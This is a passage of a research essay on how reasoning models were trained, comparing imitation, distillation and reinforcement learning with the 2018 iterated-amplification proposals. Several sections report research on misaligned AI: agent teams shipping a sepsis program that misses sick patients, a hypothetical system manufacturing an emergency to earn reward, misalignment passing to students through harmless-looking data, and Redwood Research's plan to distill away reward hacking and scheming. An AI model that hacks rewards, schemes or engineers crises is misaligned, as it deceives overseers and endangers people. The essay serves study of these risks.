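*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated the cause. In its main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It cannot do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and it would have to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore have to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

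In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted its behaviour in a team on another task.

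Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete program on patient data less often than single agents did. When they found that it would miss sick patients, they also tried to fix it less often, because the fault was usually outside their own assignment. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

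That analysis has weaknesses. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour was first given the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team's organisation themselves.

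Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and close to it on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

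These results count against the 2018 expectation that copies, because they share one aim, would be easier to organise than people. The agents had no competing interests, yet they failed in a way familiar from human organisations. The results also give some support to Yudkowsky's objection that a system made of aligned parts may not itself be aligned.

They do not directly test iterated amplification, though. In Christiano's scheme, the person who asks the questions also reads the answers and decides what to make of them, so someone always sees the whole task. In the ordinary teams, nobody was explicitly responsible for the safety of the finished program, and the successful remedy was to make one agent responsible for it. That agent is another copy of the same model, so its judgement of what is safe enough comes from its earlier training, not from how a person combines the answers.

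## Did models learn by imitation, or by reinforcement learning and then imitation?

The 2018 proposals relied on imitation for safety, because a model that copies a trusted overseer should do little that the overseer would not do. Reasoning models also learned a great deal by imitation. Their base models learned to predict human writing, and many reasoning models later learned to copy another model's reasoning. But that other model had usually gained its ability through reinforcement learning.

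### Why imitation looked safe

Cotra ranked training methods from narrow, such as copying an expert, to broad. In the broadest methods, developers reward a system based on how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences of its actions, or have it infer people's deepest long-term values and act on them. Cotra warned that fully optimizing even an "almost" right objective could be disastrous.

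One reader of Cotra's summary saw a loophole in a narrow method that frequently rewards actions the overseer considers reasonable. A system might create an emergency so that its response looked especially reasonable. Another reader suggested rewarding each step by the change in how good the situation seems to the overseer, V(s₁) − V(s₀), so that the system would lose as much reward by causing the emergency as it gained by ending it. Over a whole task, however, these changes add up to the value of the last situation minus the value of the first, so the system is again maximising an outcome. The defence was that the overseer would apply this reward only over short periods and would never have to reward an action it did not understand.

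Pure imitation has a simpler safety case, which Christiano set out in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He considered a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano thought the argument failed for inexact copies. In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, which the person never takes, but it can fail just as the person does. By many natural measures, it copies the person best by failing every time. One such measure is

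D_KL(robot ‖ person) = Σ robot's probability × ln(robot's probability / person's probability)

where the sum runs over the possible behaviours. If the robot always fails, this equals ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever succeeds slowly, the measure is infinite, because the person's probability of doing that is zero.

The developers want slow success, so they need a way to judge which differences matter. Christiano's fallback was to maximise a score, such as a rater's opinion of how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. Maximising a score gives up the simple guarantee, though Yudkowsky also doubted that an imperfect copy could provide it.

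In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced systems trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They dispute six arguments to the contrary, including one that Christiano made in 2016. Their conclusion covers systems that imitate people, whereas most distillation of reasoning now trains a model to imitate another model that was trained with reinforcement learning.

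### Two meanings of distillation

The model in the 2018 experiments copied only final answers, and Christiano and colleagues described the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training". In trace distillation, the student mainly copies the teacher's working. Developers have since added on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores what the student writes.

| | Distillation in iterated amplification | Trace distillation | On-policy distillation |
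|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A person with copies of the model | Usually a stronger reasoning model | One or more specialist models |
| Author of the training text | The teacher | The teacher | The student |
| What the student copies | Final answers | Reasoning and answers | The teacher's probabilities for each token |
| Usual purpose | To make a slow system fast | To pass on reasoning cheaply | To combine skills in one model |

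The first kind saves the computation spent on intermediate steps every time someone uses the model. The second saves the computation needed to discover how to reason, but the student still has to write out its reasoning.

### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

Researchers began copying o1 within weeks of its release. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, prompted o1 through its public interface to write long solutions. They took a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it first on existing solutions rewritten in more detail, then on tens of thousands of o1's solutions. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They warned that a copied model is limited by the model it learns from,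 and that laboratories were copying o1 without saying so.

DeepSeek did this openly on a larger scale. It trained six Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 samples it had prepared while making R1, and gave them no reinforcement learning. The smallest solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, about three times GPT-4o's score in the same tests. DeepSeek also took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and trained it directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two results:

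| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Copying R1's samples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Copying did better on every test, and training the student this way takes much less computing. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning from a base model typically takes several times, or even tens of times, as many chips and as much training time as copying does. But someone must first train the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

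A much smaller set of traces can also help. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. The trained model solved half of the AIME problems. DeepSeek's version reached 72.6% with 800 times as many samples. This suggests that the first traces mostly teach a model to use knowledge it already has.

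The advantage of copying varies. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek's model trained by copying averages 71.6, compared with 58.5 for the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, while Mistral found a gap of less than two points for a 24-billion-parameter model. Copying reasoning can also weaken other skills. In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025), the distilled Qwen and Llama models improved slightly overall, but several got worse at understanding text, extracting information or writing.

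In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by training several small models with each on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in almost every case, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The difference is most likely due to the teachers. The teacher in this study was usually a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned from those same questions, whereas DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was about 20 times the size of its Qwen student.

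Copying followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone in the models small enough to test. Copying did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. For example, suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance on every problem. The first is more accurate with one attempt, but with eight attempts it still solves only 50% of the problems, while the second solves 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. The second is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing this way from problems it never solves.

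### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation gives a student guidance on text that it wrote itself, including its mistakes. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, cites this advantage over copying the teacher's text. The usual objective is to minimise, on average over the student's own answers,

Σₜ [ln π_student(yₜ) − ln π_teacher(yₜ)]

where yₜ is the token at position t and each probability depends on the text before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the sum, and training discourages it. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the token adds −0.47, and training encourages it. An answer of 5,000 tokens therefore provides 5,000 pieces of feedback, while an outcome reward provides one.

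This is the measure from the block-stacking example, with the student in place of the robot. It discourages the student from writing anything the teacher would almost never write, but the student may lose some of the teacher's variety. Trace distillation uses the measure in the other direction, penalising the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote. The student then keeps more of the teacher's variety but, as Javaheri and colleagues explain, may make more mistakes.

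In 2026 several developers used on-policy distillation to merge specialists, as DeepSeek did for V4. Upstage merged twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. They did not all fit on its chips, so it loaded them one at a time as needed. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging five specialists in areas such as software engineering and web coding. KAT-Coder's developers rejected averaging the specialists' parameters, as DeepSeek did, and also rejected training one model on each area in turn.

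*Motif 3* (2026) describes the clearest example of reinforcement learning followed by imitation, a model that merges seven specialists. Six of the seven learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When the student model learned from the specialists, the developers switched off the automatic checks, so it received no outcome reward directly at that stage. By contrast, the method behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash can add outcome rewards to the teachers' token scores, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

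Researchers have not settled whether the student has to write the text itself. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites evidence that simply training the student to copy the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists are still similar to the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that such copying, when well tuned, does as well as on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation also has trouble when teacher and student have learned from very different examples. In one test from *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student struggled to learn from tool-use and medical teachers that had been trained on examples, but fully matched a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning.

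These merges resemble Cotra's loop in that a model learns from a combination of models stronger than itself. In the loop, though, the strength comes from a person and several copies doing better together than one copy can. Each specialist is stronger mainly because it was trained with rewards or good examples, and merging gives the student a wider range of skills but no new way to surpass its teachers.

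### Do faults come across with the skills?

A model trained by imitation can inherit the flaws of whatever it imitates. This worried people less in 2018, because the model was meant to imitate a person with helpers. A model trained on outcome rewards may have learned to exploit them, and models trained to imitate it may learn to do the same.

Early measurements showed small, mixed changes. Huang, Zou and colleagues trained a general-purpose Qwen model on about 5,000 of o1's mathematics solutions, together with Chinese translations. Its average score on three safety tests fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, while its score on a test of resisting false suggestions from the user rose from 89.7% to 92.7%. The researchers attributed the small drop in safety to the lack of explicit safety examples in the data, not to any fault in o1.

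Faults can also pass through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed an OpenAI model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the new copy answered "owl" over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

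They then used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of normal teachers. The misalignment also spread through chains of thought that the teacher wrote for school mathematics problems, even when the researchers kept only those with correct answers and no visible sign of misalignment.

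The effect generally vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, and a simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about JΔ_T. If the student starts from the original weights and takes one small step of size η towards matching those outputs, its weights change by

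Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖²

This cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has no such relationship to Δ_T.

R1's distilled models started from Qwen and Llama, not from DeepSeek's base model, so they probably couldn't pick up faults through this hidden route, although they could still copy any fault visible in the samples. The hidden route is more of a concern when developers train a student to imitate specialists that share its starting weights.

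Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using distillation to remove a model's faults. Suppose developers can only make a model capable enough by training it on tasks where it often hacks the reward, and this training turns it into a schemer, a model that secretly works against them. They could then teach it to stop hacking on one set of tasks, collect its work on those tasks, filter out any remaining hacks and train the original base model on what is left. If the scheming came only from the reward hacking, the new model might gain the skills without the scheming.

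Filtering may be easier during distillation than during the original reinforcement learning. Many attempts in the original training are partly hacks and partly useful, so removing them all would sacrifice too much ability. Reinforcement learning would also train the model to get around the filter, which distillation does not do. Distillation also takes little enough compute that developers could try it several times.

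Redwood Research calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and lists several ways the plan could fail. Some hacks or acts of sabotage might be too subtle to filter out. Training might also favour scheming in any sufficiently capable model, whatever the data. Or the remaining samples might contain so much information about the old model that the new one develops the same internal structure, even if no sample contains a bad action. *Subliminal Learning* makes the last possibility more serious, because the plan's central case copies skills back into the same base model that the faulty model came from. A different base model might avoid the problem, but Redwood Research expects distillation to take more compute if the student also has to learn what the teacher gained in pretraining.

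DeepSeek did something similar when it retrained R1's base model on filtered samples from an improved version of that model. It kept samples with correct answers and readable reasoning, so the filter would not remove a sample that used a hack to get the right answer.

### Can a copy keep learning?

In March 2026 the researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He argued that imitation can pass on what a system has learned but not its ability to keep learning. This was one of his reasons for doubting that iterated amplification could produce very powerful AI, though he did not claim that language models in general could never become superintelligent.

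Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout, starting with random moves and changing its weights as it improves. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, is trained on this whole process to predict the program's next move. The designers then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kind of play it was trained on, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the program would. To keep improving, it would have to simulate millions of changes to the program's weights using only the temporary activity inside a fixed network.

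Some readers replied that a reasoning model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that notes help only if the model can understand them. He imagined a model whose training data contained no linear algebra, but whose context included textbooks on the subject. At every token, it would have to make sense of the textbooks and its own notes "with fresh eyes", and it would have too few steps to get from matrices to eigenvectors. One reader thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model, if inefficiently, to write explanations suited to itself. Another blamed the transformer's limited number of layers, not imitation.

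Byrnes was also unconvinced by experiments in which a network watches another system learn and then seems to learn in the same way. He had found none in which the network discovered a better strategy than any it had seen. Someone who watches a friend struggle with a video-game boss and then beats it in two tries has learned how to beat that boss rather than how to learn.

The evidence from reasoning models fits part of this argument. R1's distilled models copied a way of working through a problem within a single chain of thought. Javaheri and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to change the weights of their own distilled models again, which made the models more accurate.

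But in iterated amplification, the long-term learning happens in the training loop. Each round changes the model's weights to match a new target, so a frozen copy doesn't have to keep learning. Byrnes accepts that this kind of learning falls outside his main argument, but he doubts that a closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights.

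His objection is therefore mainly about whether the amplified system can produce anything new for the next model to copy. Christiano's test case of the general relativity textbook raises the same problem. Reinforcement learning can get around it when a checker is available. If a model finds by chance an idea that leads to a correct answer, the weight update can make that idea easier to find next time.

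## Did cheap checking of answers drive the gains?

Reasoning models made their first large gains on tasks that the 2018 proposals had treated as the easy case. o1 and R1 improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Christiano and colleagues wrote that "most useful tasks don't have an algorithmic training signal", meaning a signal that a program can provide. They aimed amplification at work such as "advancing the scientific frontier", where even people could not provide that signal.

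Training on this scale would be impractical without automatic marking. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training (10,400 steps with 512 answers each). At one minute per answer, marking them all would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

Checking answers may have made the training possible without being the main source of the new ability. Three rival explanations lead to different predictions.

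| Explanation of the gains | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The automatic check | Rewards that carry no information about correctness should not help |
| Abilities already in the base model | The base model should solve the same problems if it gets enough attempts |
| Longer thinking | Most of the gain should disappear when both models think for equally long |
| The sheer amount of reinforcement learning | Gains should continue as training grows, including on problems the base model never solves |

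### Counting attempts

Researchers usually test the base-model explanation with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems are within the model's reach at all. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

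Suppose a test has ten problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model has a 5% chance of solving each of six problems on any given attempt, and no chance of solving the other four. Training raises the 5% to 50% and leaves the model still unable to solve the other four.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| After training | 30% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is ten times as accurate on a single attempt, but it solves no problem that the original model could not. Training can even reduce pass@256. If the model also stopped using an unusual method that worked on only one of the six problems, pass@256 would fall to 50%, while pass@1 would still be 25%.

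Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 120 AIME problems. After training, pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 barely changed, going from 61.6% to 61.4%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from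 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

With enough attempts, a model can get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 school-level problems that it usually got wrong, and on 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

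Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Imitation did not have the same limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning beat its own base model however many attempts each was allowed, because R1's reasoning contained methods the smaller model did not already have.

A model can still learn something useful when its pass@256 does not improve. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let their base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens. The models differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Within 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model alone. The trained model's choices were good, but its answers had become less varied, which may be why its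 own pass@256 did not improve.

Some of these choices were simple. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Copying its other habits by rule did not work. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%, so when a model reconsiders matters more than how often.

### Problems the base model never solves

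Reinforcement learning might only help with problems the base model can already sometimes solve, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of each model's ability, trained each model on its set of solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models.

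Partial credit can also get training started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that a model never solved in full before this training. Training first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and then only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it suddenly found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

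An earlier study, ProRL, made a similar argument, reporting that long training runs let models solve problems their base models could not solve even in many attempts. With ordinary language models, it is hard to tell whether the method a model uses to solve a problem was already in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this difficulty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by creating all the pretraining data themselves.

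The model learned rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule replaces "ae" with "c", and another replaces "bc" with "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The hard test problems needed more steps than fit within the model's 256-token limit. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 problems and none of the 32 hardest.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for well-formed steps that ended in the right letter. The model learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" directly, and could then solve hard problems within 16 attempts. These combined steps became more common than the original ones only after about 12,500 rounds of training. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well because the model also copied the invalid steps in them. Reinforcement learning discourages invalid steps if they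 appear mostly in failed attempts.

The model built its new steps out of steps it already knew, and other experiments suggest that this kind of prior knowledge is generally necessary. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. A model that had learned the same skills separately, without any two-part examples, did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on familiar kinds of mathematics problem, but near-zero accuracy in most cases that required a new strategy.

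Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in this range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 on the harder problems also rose. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, so standard mathematics tests resemble the 2-to-10 range. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not enable models to solve new problems on those tests.

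A result in *AuXSpec* (November 2026) is harder to explain as sharpening. The paper describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal statements of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the model solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts. But in many of the earlier comparisons, 256 attempts were enough for base models to catch up.

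### Rewarding at random

If models learn from the check, replacing its verdicts with random ones should remove the benefit. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
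| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Much of the explanation is that the model already tended to write Python code to work through problems. It did this in 65% of its answers before the training, and those answers were right much more often than the rest, even though it couldn't run the code. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

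Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limits on how far an update can move a token's probability, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, while a rare token reaches it quickly. Random rewards push all tokens up and down equally often, but the limits cut off more of the upward pushes for rare tokens, so the model's common habits tend to grow stronger. When the researchers removed the limits, performance no longer improved reliably.

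Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a useful habit of this kind, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. The results also depend on how much earlier training a model has had. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes using true and random rewards to train checkpoints saved during a model's earlier development. Early checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with true rewards, but random rewards began to work only after further training on more specialised data, and then only in some runs.

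Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards prompt the model to retrieve memorised answers. A third group thinks the limits on updates have too little effect to matter, and reports gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, models and settings, and researchers have not settled the question.

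The choice of baseline can also make the gains look larger than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, since these are easy to add.

The random-reward results therefore show that relying on one model and one old test can be misleading, not that correct marking is unnecessary. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

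### Longer thinking and better thinking

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at using a given amount of thinking, or let it make good use of more thinking. Ord separated these effects and estimated that longer chains of thought brought most of the early gain. He found a smaller improvement when the length was fixed.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, made a finer division, using 20 published models and the reasoning models they started from. Each change in accuracy is the sum of three parts:

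change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing means giving an answer before the token limit. Reliability means getting more of the finished answers right. Reach is the later model's success on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's success on problems that the later model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

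At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Raising the limit often helped as much as more training. On one group of problems, the starting model scored 44% and the trained model 68% with a 4,000-token limit, but the starting model scored 80% with a 64,000-token limit. When the starting models already had enough tokens, the gain came mainly from reliability.

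Reach never added more than 2.1 points. When Yang sampled again or read the solutions to the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only about five held up. One of the 20 models was ProRL v2, a successor to the model in the ProRL study, and its whole gain on physics came from finishing. But all 20 started from models that could already reason at length, so these results provide little evidence about the original step from a base model to a reasoning model.

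In October 2025 Ord also estimated how much computation it takes to improve accuracy through longer thinking and through more reinforcement learning. As he read OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take about 10,000 times as much of it. A later chart for o3 was roughly consistent with this, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

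Ord extended the comparison to pretraining. Each numbered GPT model, up to GPT-4, used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that achieving the same improvement through longer thinking would take 1,000 times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning seemed to need twice as many factors of ten as thinking did, so the same improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

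The early gains took little extra computation only because developers had used so little reinforcement learning before. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises the total for the training run by about 9%. If it already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. xAI's chart for its Grok 4 model suggested that the company's reinforcement learning had matched pretraining by July 2025. Ord expected the other leading developers to reach that level soon, and the gains from small increases in total computation to end.

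These estimates are rough. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale, and most of the evidence came from one company's results on one competition.

### How far more training goes

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) offers a more systematic measurement, based on over 400,000 hours of chip time. It fits the results with an S-shaped curve:

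R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting score, C is the amount of computation, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, and C_mid is the amount of computation at which half the total gain has been reached. B determines how steeply the curve rises. For example, if a model's starting score is 20%, its ceiling is 80% and B is 1, it scores 50% at C_mid. Ten times as much computation takes it to about 75%, and another tenfold increase takes it to about 79%.

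The ceiling depends on more than the amount of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that model size mattered most in these experiments, and that a much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation to overtake an 8-billion-parameter one. This again suggests that a better base model makes the check more useful.

Developers cannot easily tell how near they are to the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, both gave reliable forecasts for up to twice the computation. That range is far too short to test Ord's millionfold estimate.

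The four explanations are therefore more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Pretraining supplied most of the component skills, and checking answers selected the attempts that used them well. Training then made those attempts more common and taught models to use longer chains of thought. Checking contributed most on new problems and on problems the model solved only occasionally.

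### The proofs of 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems went well beyond school competition problems. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is computationally hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

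On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson covered these in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Like the October proof, the VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions that the Lean proof checker can verify. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared that month.

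These proofs rule out the strongest version of the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has. The models could not have recalled the proofs from human writing, because nobody had written them. Yue and colleagues made a narrower claim, that base models can already find the solutions given enough attempts. Testing that would require giving the underlying base models hundreds of attempts at the same conjectures. The proofs also cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed, as opposed to larger base models and longer thinking.

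For long proofs, however, the distinction between sharpening old abilities and creating new ones becomes less clear. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 correct choices in a row, and a base model makes each one correctly 99% of the time. It completes the proof in about 0.004% of attempts, so even 256 attempts give it only about a 1% chance of success. If training raises the accuracy of each choice to 99.9%, the model succeeds in about 37% of attempts. Training has only made the base model's most likely choices more likely, yet the trained model can find a proof that the base model would almost never complete. Real models can notice mistakes and go back, but small improvements in accuracy still add up over a long proof.

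Yue and colleagues mostly tested small models on problems with short solutions, where this effect is weakest. Their result still describes many ordinary training runs well, but it does not set a limit on what reasoning models can discover. Ord expected the easy gains from reinforcement learning to end soon, which is harder to judge because he also thought longer thinking would keep bringing progress.

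In their 2018 table, Christiano and colleagues placed scientific discovery among the tasks with no clear training signal, but a proof checker supplies one for much of mathematics. It can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the proof is illuminating or the question worth asking. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics.

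## What happened on the tasks that nobody can check cheaply?

Developers now train models on many tasks that no program can mark, usually by having another model mark them. Models have improved quickly at these tasks, but the marking still depends on people who can recognise a good result. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks where people can't recognise one, such as the transit system example in their 2018 table.

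Many tasks fall between these extremes. A doctor can judge medical advice, and a mathematician can judge a proof written in ordinary language, but neither can do it millions of times. The published training methods mostly deal with tasks like these.

### A checklist for each question

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal for questions in medicine and science:

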